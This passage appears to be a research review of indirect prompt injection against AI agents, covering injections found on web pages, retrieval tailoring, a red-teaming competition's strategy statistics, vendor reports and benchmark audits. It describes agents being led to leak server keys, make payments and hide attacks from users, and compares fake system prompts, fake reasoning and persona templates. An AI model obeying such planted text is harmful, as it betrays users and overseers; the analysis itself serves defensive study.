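Injections also tend to stay up. The researchers searched the Internet Archive for older copies of the Common Crawl pages. Among pages with a copy from each period, 93.1% already had an injection three months earlier, 77.3% six months earlier and 65.8% a year earlier.

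These figures come from tracing the history of pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so they leave out any injection added and removed before then. Injections appeared less durable in the browser check, where 1,583 of the 4,608 in page elements, about a third, had gone by January as adverts expired and forms changed. The two checks cover different sets of pages. The archive search also included injections in headers, which an operator can set once for a whole site and forget, whereas text in a job advert is probably removed when the job is no longer advertised.

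### Getting retrieved

An injection can affect a model only after a tool returns the page that contains it. Many research systems and company assistants find documents with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system also turns the user's question into numbers and returns the documents whose numbers are closest, perhaps the top five.

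In their USENIX Security paper *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests mostly skipped the retrieval step. In some, the user asked about the latest email, which was the malicious one. In others, the malicious text was the only document in the collection. Such tests can show what a model does with an injection, but not whether the injection would have reached the model in the first place.

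Chang and colleagues used 11 standard collections for testing search, each with between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, on subjects such as medicine, finance and fact-checking. They took 100 ordinary questions for each collection and planted one malicious document per question. A plain injection never ranked among the top five results in any of the collections. This makes sense, because a command to ignore other sources has less in common with a question about a company's pension scheme than thousands of real documents do.

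Tailoring the document to one particular question changed the result. Tailored documents reached the top five almost every time in most of the collections, and usually more than 80% of the time in the two hardest. Tailoring cost less than a dollar per question. It worked less well where many real documents closely matched the question, because the planted one had more competition.

A tailored document could also take over the model once retrieved. In one test, the user asked a group of cooperating AI agents to summarise emails on a common topic. In over 80% of trials, a single planted email got GPT-4o to send out the private keys used to log in to servers.

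The attacker in these tests knew what the user would ask and could test his text against the target's embedding model. A stranger might lack these advantages. Text tailored for one embedding model often did worse on another. In the weakest pairing that Chang and colleagues describe, documents tailored for a small open model reached the top five only 10% of the time when the system used OpenAI's model. They conclude that a successful attacker probably needs to know the target's embedding model or make a good guess.

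The finding that plain injections are never retrieved is also limited, because the planted documents in these tests contained only the injection. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web are attached to real pages, which a search tool may return for their legitimate content. For example, a job advert with a hidden line for AI applicants still matches a search for that job, so the line is retrieved with the advert and needs no tailoring. Some users also skip the search by giving the assistant an address or opening a page in a browser with an AI sidebar.

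Chang's result therefore matters most for an attacker trying to reach people with his own document, and less for a site owner with an established page. These tests also left out the signals besides similarity of meaning that web search engines use to rank pages, such as links from other sites.

### What survives conversion

After a tool fetches a page, software decides which parts the model sees. Khodayari and colleagues compared four common formats.

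- Plain text keeps the words and throws away the code around them. Headers and code comments normally disappear. Text that the page hides by styling usually stays, because the converter ignores the styling, and the model then can't tell that a human visitor would not have seen it.
- HTML is the page's source code. It includes comments, metadata and the styling instructions that hide text.
- The raw response is the source code together with the HTTP headers.
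- A snapshot is a structured outline of the page as a browser displays it.

An injection's format largely determines whether it can reach a model. Only 30% of the 15,387 injections were in ordinary page elements, where a plain-text converter would probably keep them. Half were in headers, which reach a model only if it receives the raw response. An assistant that reads pages as plain text would therefore probably miss most of the known injections, though the ones it did receive would look like ordinary sentences.

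Email works in a similar way, since many messages are small web pages. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test from August 2026 at the security company Forcepoint. He used common HTML techniques to hide an instruction in an email, then gave the email to a summariser that had no protection. The hidden text took over the summary in every run, though a product with filters could behave differently.

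### Asking 13 models for a summary

To test how models respond to injections from real pages, Khodayari and colleagues removed duplicates from their collection, picked 100 injections at random and took one page for each. They gave each page to 13 models in all four formats and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 runs. Eleven of the models were open and two, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, were closed. The researchers read every answer to see whether the model had followed the injection and whether it had pointed it out.

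| Format | Model followed the injection | Run ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The three smallest models, with at most 8 billion parameters, followed injections most often. On plain text they followed 8.0% of them, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. Across all formats, the small models followed 4.2%, the large open models 1.2%, and the medium-sized and closed models 0.6% each.

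The errors make HTML and raw responses look safer than they are. A page's source code can be many times longer than its text, and some pages were too long for some models to process. These runs produced no summary, and the researchers counted them as cases where the model did not follow the injection, even though it could not read the page.

However, errors probably don't explain the whole difference. Leaving out the failed runs raises the rate only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses. For errors to explain the full gap with plain text, the model would have had to follow the injection in about 14% of the failed runs, which is well above the rate for even the small models on plain text.

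Khodayari and colleagues think the page's code helps the model because a sentence inside a comment, or next to code that hides it, looks less like part of the article. This is plausible, but the test did not separate it from two other explanations. The injection is a tiny part of what the model reads in a long page of code, and a snapshot may leave out hidden text altogether, so the model has no injection to follow.

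The researchers do not report how many of the 100 injections were still present after conversion to plain text. If only half were, the models followed about 7.8% of the injections they received. The 3.9% figure is therefore best read as the rate for pages that contain an injection somewhere. The rate for injections that reach the model could be considerably higher.

The closed models pointed out an injection in 25.1% of their runs, the medium-sized models in 20.7%, the large open models in 13.8% and the small ones in 4.8%. A model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway in only six of the 5,200 runs. For example, it switched to German or gave the requested output along with a warning about the page. Dong and colleagues saw the same in Qwen3-8B. A warning in a summary therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest of the summary is sound.

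These rates come from tests of crude text on a simple task. Most of the injections were not written for an assistant summarising a page, and skilled attackers wrote hardly any of them. An injection counted as successful if it made the model return random numbers, although the user would have noticed at once. The models had no tools, so the test can't show whether an agent would have gone on to do something harmful. The researchers also report the results by model and format, not by technique, so it is unclear whether the few persona prompts worked any better than the blunt commands. Tests with skilled attackers, who can revise their text until it works, produce much higher rates.

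Multiplying one page in 124,000 by 3.9% gives about one obeyed injection in every three million random pages read as plain text. This estimate is rough because the test gave each distinct wording equal weight, while a few templates account for most instances on the web, and because the count of pages containing injections is too low. Even so, it suggests that a person who asks for a few summaries a day is unlikely to be affected by the kind of text that was on the web in late 2025. The risk is higher for a company that processes millions of pages or an agent that works mostly with job applications.

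### What security companies have found

In April 2026, Google published a scan of the same archive. Its researchers searched for well-known injection phrases, had Gemini judge whether each passage belonged on its page, then checked the results by hand. They compared several monthly editions of two to three billion pages each and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025.

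Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google also doesn't say in the post whether it adjusted the figure for differences in size between the archive's monthly editions. The figure covers three months and one search method. The scan missed most social media because the archive leaves it out, and Google plans to cover that in a separate study.

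Google's findings on the content of these pages agree well with the academic count. Some pages contained pranks, including a hidden instruction to change the assistant's tone of voice, which is similar to a persona prompt but milder. Others gave AI summarisers helpful guidance, promoted a business or tried to keep AI agents out, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files, and most looked like experiments by individual site owners. It saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

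In the same week, Forcepoint published ten examples from live websites in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. They include instructions for an agent to provide an access key, visit a site's administration page, delete what may be a backup folder, and pay 5,000 dollars through PayPal. Several were in code comments, and others were hidden by styling. Two imitated the labels of a system prompt, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models give weight to a text's claimed source.

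Sewani treats all ten as attacks, but some may be innocent. The text that asks for a key also mentions a "flag", the word for the hidden answer in hacking competitions, so the page may be a puzzle. Another is labeled "AI funnies", which Sewani reads as a cover story but which could equally be true. A third asks for a poem about corn. The ten examples, which Forcepoint picked out by trigger phrase, show that such text exists and where people hide it. They can't show how common it is, because Sewani doesn't say how many pages Forcepoint searched. He also didn't test whether any model would comply. He acknowledges that trigger phrases also flag articles about security, which is a problem for any filter built on them.

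*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, seems at first to contradict the finding that personas are rare. It lists 22 techniques from the team's own detections and describes the jailbreak methods as mainly "social engineering-style prompts", such as claims of a special developer mode and DAN-style personas. It also mentions malicious requests presented as legitimate tests, which is a form of simulation framing.

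The two findings are compatible. Unit 42's category covers any persuasive wording, and the team includes even a bare command to delete a database. Unit 42 also started from what its security products detect, while Khodayari and colleagues started from a public archive in which most injections belong to ordinary site owners. People with criminal aims may well use personas more often, but neither source gives a percentage that would settle this. Khodayari and colleagues note that neither Unit 42 nor Google estimates how common injections are on the public web.

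Unit 42's most striking case is a scam advert for "military glasses". The page contained 24 injection attempts, hidden in different ways and meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advert. This attacker was more determined than almost any in the archive. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working advert checker. It says defenders know little about which techniques succeed, so it ranks attacks by the harm they are meant to do.

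Only Zscaler, another security company, tested models on live criminal pages. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns. One uses a fake documentation page for programmers to tell AI agents that they need to buy a three-dollar licence to fix an error. Its operators filled the page with keywords so it would appear in searches, a cruder answer to the retrieval problem that Chang and colleagues studied. The other uses a copy of a cryptocurrency site with hidden text presenting it as the genuine one.

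Zscaler built an agent with a browser and a payment tool and ran it with 26 models. Four made the payment: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the fake cryptocurrency site, Zscaler asked the models which addresses were trustworthy. No model accepted the fake when it could also see the official site. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone.

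Four models out of 26 is about 15%, but this can't be compared with the 3.9% in the summarisation test, because Zscaler counts models and Khodayari and colleagues count runs. A model that paid once might refuse the next time. Zscaler also deliberately gave its agent no spending limit, to measure the worst case, and no real money was involved. The payment page used a false claim about a licence and didn't need a jailbreak. It showed human visitors the same payment options, so an agent could pay because it believed the page, without obeying an instruction from a stranger.

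The test doesn't show how many agents visit such pages or whether any has paid. The cryptocurrency wallet on the page had received money, but in larger amounts than the page asked for, and Zscaler suspects the money came from earlier scams. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), nevertheless reports "financial losses" in an AI-written summary. Zscaler established only that the pages were live and that four models paid in a sandbox.

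## How well do role-play and persona prompts work when they come through a tool?

Models seldom followed the injections in real web pages they summarised, but most of those injections were crude and written for other targets. To learn how well a persona prompt can work at its best, researchers need attackers who revise their text until it succeeds. Gray Swan AI, a security company, recruited such attackers for a public competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

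### The competition

Each of the 41 scenarios began partway through a conversation. A user had given an AI agent an ordinary task, and the material the agent was reading had a gap for the participant to fill. In one scenario, the user wanted to know about urgent emails, and the participant wrote part of a marketing email in the inbox. The participant had to get the agent to mark a message about an important deadline as read, then leave it out of the summary.

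In eighteen scenarios, the agent had tools for jobs such as shopping, finance and home automation. In fifteen, it worked on a software project. In the other eight, it operated a graphical interface through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, which developers call computer use.

In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, including details such as the recipient of a message. A language model then scored the agent's reply on up to three conditions, always including that the reply must not give the attack away. Seven scenarios used only the first check, and two used only the second.

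After the researchers removed duplicates, 464 participants had made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) had succeeded. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. The success rate among submissions was 12.8%. Dziemian and colleagues base their rates on all attempts throughout, including the many that participants never submitted.

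Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds and Gemini in all 37. (The main results exclude the other four scenarios, which were part of a pilot round.) General ability explained little of the difference between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

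The attack success rate was 4.82% for tool use, 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding. The coding scenarios came from transcripts of real coding agents, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that these scenarios resembled the models' safety training more closely. The order varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was most vulnerable in computer use, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 8.9% in tool use.

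All these rates are lower than the rate of harmful actions because they count only cases where the reply also met the conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the conditions in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's reply met them in only 23.7% of the cases where it took the harmful action, so it took that action in roughly 2% of attempts. The cases left out still matter, because a private file sent to a stranger has been leaked even if the agent tells the user.

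### Personas against other strategies

The researchers used language models to label the techniques in the attacks, grouped the labels into clusters and reduced them, partly by hand, to 27 strategies. Then they matched the strategies to every attempt. The table lists the strategies closest to the jailbreaks that users type, with a few others for comparison.

| Strategy | Success rate | Attempts using it | Share of all attempts |
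|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reasoning: text that imitates the model's private thoughts | 4.3% | 13,878 | 5% |
| Simulation, game or fiction | 3.7% | 9,263 | 3% |
| Fake conversation: invented messages from the user and the assistant | 3.7% | 56,909 | 21% |
| Fake system prompt | 3.6% | 81,879 | 30% |
| Open command to break the rules | 3.4% | 50,086 | 18% |
| Posing as an authority or the user | 3.4% | 111,270 | 41% |
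| Persona overwrite: tells the model that it is something else | 3.3% | 13,783 | 5% |
| Redefining words so that the harmful action sounds harmless | 1.9% | 34,273 | 13% |

Participants competing for prize money mostly avoided personas and simulations. They posed as an authority or the user about eight times as often as they gave the model a new persona. Role play is also rare on the open web, where only 2% of injections use it, whereas nearly all early user jailbreaks involved some pretending. One likely reason is that participants wanted a specific tool call, often one that would have been legitimate if the user had asked for it, so forging a request from the user was a more direct approach.

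Simulation framing did slightly better than persona overwrites, at 3.7% to 3.3%. Chance alone could produce a gap of that size. The standard error of a difference between two rates, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is

√( 0.037 × 0.963 / 9,263 + 0.033 × 0.967 / 13,783 ) ≈ 0.0025

or 0.25 percentage points. The gap of 0.4 points is therefore about 1.6 standard errors, and researchers usually look for about two before they treat a difference as real. Rounding adds some doubt, since rates published to one decimal place are compatible with anything from about 1.2 to 2.0 standard errors.

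The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which they clearly aren't. The 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts, and someone with a promising prompt would try many small variations of it. When attempts come in batches of *m* with a correlation of ρ within each batch, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. The paper doesn't report either value, but even modest hypothetical ones, such as 50 attempts per batch and a correlation of 0.05, would make the variance 3.45 times as large. The gap between simulation and persona would then shrink to about 0.9 standard errors, which is unremarkable.

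The same correction reduces fake reasoning's lead over personas from about 4.3 standard errors to 2.3. This lead is consistent with experiments by Ye and colleagues, in which text that imitated a model's own reasoning worked much better than the same argument in neutral language.

Two further problems affect all the comparisons, and more data of the same kind wouldn't fix them. Each attempt used four strategies on average. An attack that announces a new persona may also pose as a system prompt and tell the agent to keep quiet, and its success then counts towards all three strategies. This makes the rates more similar, which may be why 24 of the 27 strategies fall between 3.0% and 4.3%. Readers also can't tell from these rates how much the persona contributed.

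The other problem is that participants chose which models to attack. The competition hid the models' names, but participants could notice that some were easier to attack. Suppose two strategies worked equally well, but people using one aimed an extra 5% of their attempts at a model with an 8.5% success rate instead of one with a 0.5% rate. That alone would raise the strategy's overall rate by 0.4 points, the entire gap between simulation and persona. The paper gives each strategy's rate across all models and the top few strategies for each model family, which isn't enough to correct for this.

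The ranking is thus weak evidence about which framing works best, but better evidence that neither has a large advantage. If personas were several times as effective as a forged system prompt when they came through a tool, some of that difference should have shown up in nearly 14,000 attempts, even with the mixing.

### One template in 21 scenarios

Simulation framing looks much stronger in another part of the results. The researchers collected 2,679 successful attacks, taking up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and searched for groups with almost identical wording. The largest group had 63 attacks, all by one participant. Its template presents the conversation as a simulated environment with a control panel that overrides the normal rules. With minor changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

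The next most successful template, which imitates a formal document announcing new rules, was far less successful and worked in eight scenarios on five models. A template that gives the model a made-up "alignment" mode, and so resembles a persona prompt, worked in five scenarios on five models.

Simulation framing can have an ordinary success rate and also produce the template that works in the most scenarios. The success rate averages every attempt that uses a simulation, including clumsy ones, but a template counts as breaking a scenario if it succeeds there once. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 3.7%, someone who makes 19 attempts in a scenario has a better than even chance of breaking it, and someone who makes 100 has a 98% chance. A persistent participant could therefore break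 many scenarios with a template that was no better than average.

The template may well have been better than average, but its success rate is unknown because the paper doesn't give the number of failed attempts with it. Nine models and 21 scenarios make up to 189 combinations, and the 63 attacks can cover at most 63 of them, so the figures don't show that the template worked on every model in every scenario.

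Because the template succeeded on nine models by several developers, Dziemian and colleagues reasonably infer that many models share a weakness, probably in how they learn to follow instructions. It is less clear whether the fiction makes the template work. The template also claims special authority for its control panel, and a model might respond to that claim without accepting the simulation. Separating the two effects would require testing one version with only the claim of authority and another with only the fiction, which was outside the competition's purpose.

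### From one model to another

Attackers often can't practise on the model they want to attack, so it matters whether text that works on one model also works on others. The researchers reran their collection of successful attacks on all 13 models and two more, leaving out the computer-use attacks for models that can't read images.

The attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. These rates are far higher than in the competition because every attack in the collection had already worked on at least one model. Each model's rate also includes the attacks that had already worked on that model, which favours models with few such attacks. Of the 2,679 attacks, 44 came from Opus and 344 from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

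Attacks mostly transferred from harder models to easier ones. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the 276 attacks from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone who practises on an easy target therefore learns little that helps against a hard one, but an attack that beats the hardest model will probably work on many others.

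Part of this asymmetry comes from selection. An attack that succeeds against a strong model is likely to be a strong attack, so it will probably work against weaker models too. The attack is still just as useful to an attacker, but the result doesn't show by itself that the models share one particular flaw.

Successful attacks did not always work again on the same model either. On the Claude and GPT models, they worked again at least half the time. Most of the competition's verdicts are based on a single run, so some of the successes were partly luck, and no doubt some of the failures were too.

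In the reruns, written-out tool calls, fake delimiters and fake messages from the user or assistant had the highest success rates, at around 30%. Fake reasoning reached 27%. All of these strategies imitate the format of a conversation or the agent's own output, and none depends on a character or a story.

### Does thinking help?

Many newer models can write out private reasoning, often called thinking, before they answer. In theory, this could help a model recognise that instructions in a marketing email are suspicious. The organisers turned thinking off for most models to make the comparison fair to those without it. The exceptions were Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5.

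The study's only comparison is between two versions of Kimi K2. The reruns succeeded 35% of the time on the version without thinking and 30% on the version with it. The difference is about 3.7 standard errors if the 2,449 attacks are independent, though many are variations on each other. The collection includes 211 attacks that participants developed against the thinking version, which should have made that version look worse. But most of the other attacks came from models with thinking turned off, and those may work better on another model without thinking. The paper's notes list the two versions as separate models, so their training may also differ.

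Five points on one model is weak evidence for a general claim, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst rate in the competition with thinking on. Gray Swan's earlier competition, in spring 2025, also gave mixed results. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, while longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. They suggest that extra reasoning helps only if the model uses it to look for attacks.

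### What the attackers had that a stranger would lack

Participants in the Arena could read the conversation up to the point where their text appeared. They also knew the exact action they had to get the model to take, including the tool's name and the details to fill in. A stranger who plants text on a web page doesn't know who will read it, what that person has asked for or which tools the agent has. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off the filters that normally screen a model's inputs and outputs.

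For these reasons Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn. That description fits what the attackers knew but not how skilled they were, because the average includes beginners as well as experts, and a successful attacker can reuse their best text. An attack also counted as a failure if the agent mentioned it in the reply, even when the harm was done. Each agent had only one turn, so attackers couldn't build up to a request over several messages.

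Deployed agents also read much more than participants could write. At a success rate of 0.5%, an agent that reads 1,000 injections as good as the competition's would fall for about five. Injections are rare on the public web, so very few agents will probably encounter that many. The calculation matters more for an agent that a determined person can reach repeatedly, for example by email.

### Is a tool a better way in than the chat box?

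If models learned their refusals mainly from users' requests, an attack might succeed more often in tool output than in the user's own message. In the 2025 competition, Zou and colleagues invited people to attack 22 models in 44 scenarios, either by talking to the agent or by planting text in its data. The success rates, shown in the table by the type of rule the agent broke, seem at first to confirm this idea.

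| What the agent did | Direct attack | Indirect attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Took a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Produced forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Adopted a conflicting objective | 7.0% | no figure |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Overall, indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones. They also did better in every category with figures for both, so the mix of categories doesn't explain the gap.

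The scenarios may explain some of it. The appendix labels its examples as direct or indirect, which suggests that the two routes often involved different tasks. In one direct scenario, a user asks a medical clerk agent for another patient's records, and the system prompt expressly forbids looking up anyone but the current user. In the paper's example of an indirect attack, a planted log entry gets an agent to change file permissions, which system administrators do all the time. If the indirect tasks asked for actions that looked more normal, they would have been easier even with the same wording and route.

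The rates also have an unclear denominator. Just over 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%, but the overall rate in the table is 12.7%. The paper divides successes by user sessions, and a session can contain several attempts. A direct attacker can argue with the agent over many messages, while an indirect attacker may start afresh each time, so the effort per session might differ between the two routes.

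Participants also chose their own routes and targets, so although the 2025 figures show that indirect attacks were highly effective on the models of that time, they can't show how much of the effect came from the tool. They also don't separate the results for personas or simulations from those for other wording on either route. Zou and colleagues list replacement system prompts, fake reasoning and false claims that a new session has begun among the most common successful strategies.

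The success rate of indirect attacks was 27.1% in the first competition and 3.2% in the second, but the drop isn't entirely due to better models. The second competition divided by attempts instead of sessions, usually required the agent to hide the attack, and used different scenarios. How easily agents seem to break also depends on how many attacks are tried. When Zou and colleagues turned 4,700 of their best attacks into a benchmark, one attack per scenario succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With 10 to 100 attacks per scenario, nearly every model failed in nearly every scenario.

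### A test that changed only the wording

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) kept the injection's goal fixed and varied its presentation, whereas participants in a competition change everything at once. Rashidi gave GPT-4o-mini 20 office tasks and added an injection to the first tool result. In each task, the injection asked for the same harmful action in four styles. The neutral version was a plain note, the helpful version claimed the action would benefit the user, the authority version imitated an urgent official order, and the persona version told the agent that it had switched to a mode with a new job.

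The persona version succeeded in 15 of the 20 tasks, the authority version in 12, the helpful version in 11 and the neutral version in five. Rashidi compared the other three versions only with the authority version, and none of those differences was statistically significant. The difference between authority and neutral came closest (*p* = 0.054).

The comparison between persona and neutral is more interesting for this question. Fisher's exact test on 15 and five successes out of 20 gives a *p* of about 0.004. Four styles make six possible pairs, so picking out the largest gap calls for a correction. Multiplying *p* by six gives about 0.023, still below the usual threshold of 0.05. The test treats the two sets of tasks as independent, although they were the same 20 tasks. A paired test would need the result for each task.

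In this experiment, a persona probably worked better than a bare instruction, but there is no good evidence that it worked better than an official-sounding order or a claim to be helpful. The experiment used only one sentence pattern per style, on one small model from 2024, with no repeats. Another persona might do worse, and a model trained against this kind of text might ignore all four styles. The whole study cost 36 cents to run and had 460 trials, including those on position and the number of turns.

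Rashidi also moved the authority injection to later tool results. It succeeded in 60% of tasks when placed in the first result, 20% in the second, 10% in the third and none in the fourth or fifth. Many tasks needed only one tool call, so later injections usually failed because the agent finished before reaching them, rather than because it had become more resistant.

The success rate is the share of runs in which the agent read the injection, multiplied by the share of those in which it obeyed:

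| Position | Read the injection | Obeyed after reading it | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 18 of 20 | 12 of 18 | 60% |
| Second result | 7 of 20 | 4 of 7 | 20% |
| Third result | 7 of 20 | 2 of 7 | 10% |

The success rate in the second position was 20%, and it would have been 23% if the agent had obeyed as readily there as in the first. Nearly all of the drop from the first position to the second therefore came from injections the agent never read. Obedience may have fallen in the third position, but two cases out of seven are too few to tell. None of the tasks needed a fourth or fifth tool result, which largely explains the zeros in those positions.

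Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the injections in the same tasks. In nine of the 20 runs with an injection in the first result, it never called a tool, so it never saw the injection. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and didn't follow the injection. Zero out of 11 would be unsurprising even if the true rate of following these injections were as high as one in five.

### How much of a success rate is the test itself?

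A benchmark can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Shaw (2026, *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*) audited one benchmark for indirect prompt injection and found that 39 of its 43 attacks (91%) had never reached the agent. The software inserted an injection only if the description of its location matched one of four exact phrases. Otherwise, the test ran without the injection and still counted as an attack.

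The scoring was also faulty because it recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool that the attacker wanted, whatever the agent did with it. An agent that ignored the injection and queried a database for the user would count as compromised if the attacker had also wanted a database query. Shaw scored the same recordings of 258 runs with this method and by checking what the agent had actually asked the tool to do. The success rate was 21.7% with the faulty method and 1.2% with the check.

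One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a reported rate of 62.8% on the original benchmark. On Shaw's corrected version, it followed none of the 43 attacks, although it reached the injected text in 41 of them. Shaw does not call the model safe, because his attacks were fixed in advance and nobody adapted them to it.

The audit covers one benchmark, which Shaw doesn't name when he describes its faults, so it can't show how many others share them. The Arena avoids these two faults. Its participants wrote directly into the material the agent was reading, and its program checked the details of tool calls as well as the tool's name. Rashidi also checked the details, and he counted the runs in which the agent never reached the injection.

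The choice of judge affects the measured success rate even when there are no outright errors. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models, scored the same runs with a language model and with fixed rules. The attack success rate was 19.6% with the language model and 15.4% with the rules. That difference of about four points is ten times the gap between simulation and persona in the Arena.

Rates for the same model in different tests vary more than that.

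| Model | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% (Rashidi) | 8.4% (*INFUSE*, language-model judge) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% (*INFUSE*, language-model judge) | 60% (Rashidi, authority wording in the first result) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% (Shaw) | 85.5% (*When the Spec Sheet Lies*) |

The last figure comes from *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tested injections in synthetic compliance documents. The contrasting results for Llama 3.1 8B probably reflect differences between the tests. Shaw required a particular harmful tool call after several steps, whereas the compliance study included attacks that make a model falsify or omit information, which it can do without taking any action.

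### Newer models

Most of the models in the Arena date from 2025. Dziemian and colleagues planned to update the results quarterly through further competitions with new scenarios and the latest models.

Newer models can't be ranked because their tests differ too much. GPT-5.6 Terra followed one of Shaw's 43 attacks (2.3%), and its reply to the user mentioned only the task it had been asked to do. With so few attacks, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 12.1%.

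In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, attacks succeeded an average of 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 55.8% against the much older GPT-4o. Sonnet 5 followed none of the attacks that tried to override its instructions, 2% of those that tried to extract data and 5% of those that tried to suppress information. These rates are all below its average, so some other type of attack must have worked much more often. Against GPT-4o, attacks that tried to override its instructions succeeded 30% of the time, while attacks that falsified information succeeded every time.

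Blunt overrides can therefore have a low success rate even when false information has a much higher one. Persona prompts contain some of each, because they tell the model something untrue about itself and then ask it to act accordingly. These figures for newer models don't separate personas or simulations from other attacks, so the best comparison of the two still comes from 2025 models.

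## Can retrieved text make a model write what it would refuse a user?

Most attacks in the competitions were meant to make an agent do something, such as send a file or hide an email. A jailbreak in the strict sense makes a model write text that it would refuse if a user asked for it. Retrieved text can contribute to this in three ways. A stranger can plant a jailbreak in a page that an innocent user's assistant reads. A user who wants the forbidden text can supply a document containing the jailbreak. An ordinary page with no hostile purpose can also make the model more willing to answer a user's harmful question.

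### A jailbreak planted for someone else

Planted text can make a model produce forbidden content, as Gray Swan's 2025 competition showed. Outside a competition, this seldom benefits attackers, because they can't see the output. Someone who wants malware does better to attack a chatbot directly, where they can read the answer and try again. This may be why so few of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found were meant to remove a model's constraints.

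The exceptions are cases where the attacker benefits from someone else reading the output. A person with a grudge could plant text that makes an assistant insult whoever asks about a certain page. The 2023 pirate demonstration on Bing Chat suggests this is possible, although the pirate character didn't abuse anyone.

Spreading false advice is a more likely motive, because the seller of a useless remedy or a worthless cryptocurrency gains whenever a chatbot recommends it. The seller doesn't need a jailbreak either, since a model that refuses to invent a medical claim for a user might still repeat the same claim from a page because it treats the page as accurate.

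*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) measured how often GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 accept what an unreliable search tool returns. The models adopted the tool's answer 49% to 59% of the time when it appeared in the results. They switched to the tool's answer 33% to 40% of the time even on questions they had answered correctly without it. These rates are rough because the test used only 90 questions. For Sonnet 5, the 95% interval for switching runs from 14% to 55%.

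Bad advice has also reached real users without an attacker. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) cites misleading AI search summaries about cancer, liver function tests and mental health. The fake cryptocurrency site Zscaler reported shows that people do plant misleading financial text on live pages, but Zscaler showed models treating it as true only in laboratory tests.

If a bot replies in public, an attacker might also plant text to embarrass its operator or spread a slogan. Everyone can see the replies, so he doesn't need a separate way to get the output back. Grok 4 giving its surname as "MechaHitler" shows how this could work, but the name came from a meme, not an attacker, and xAI's account doesn't show that Grok would have refused a user who asked it to use that name.

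### A document the user brings

A user who uploads a file or gives the assistant a URL can be the attacker. This attacker chooses the text and reads the answer directly, so they don't have to hope a search engine will retrieve the text or find a way to have the output sent to them.

In 2024, several groups of researchers tested a related attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. The attacker adds malicious documents to the collection that the system searches. *PoisonedRAG* used such documents to plant false information, and *Pandora* used them to jailbreak GPTs, the customised chatbots that people can build on ChatGPT.

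An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) later found in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* that attack text developed for ordinary chat usually failed once the system added documents. Tailoring the text to the documents helped only partly. One difficulty is that the attack text is also part of the search query, so it can change which documents the system finds.

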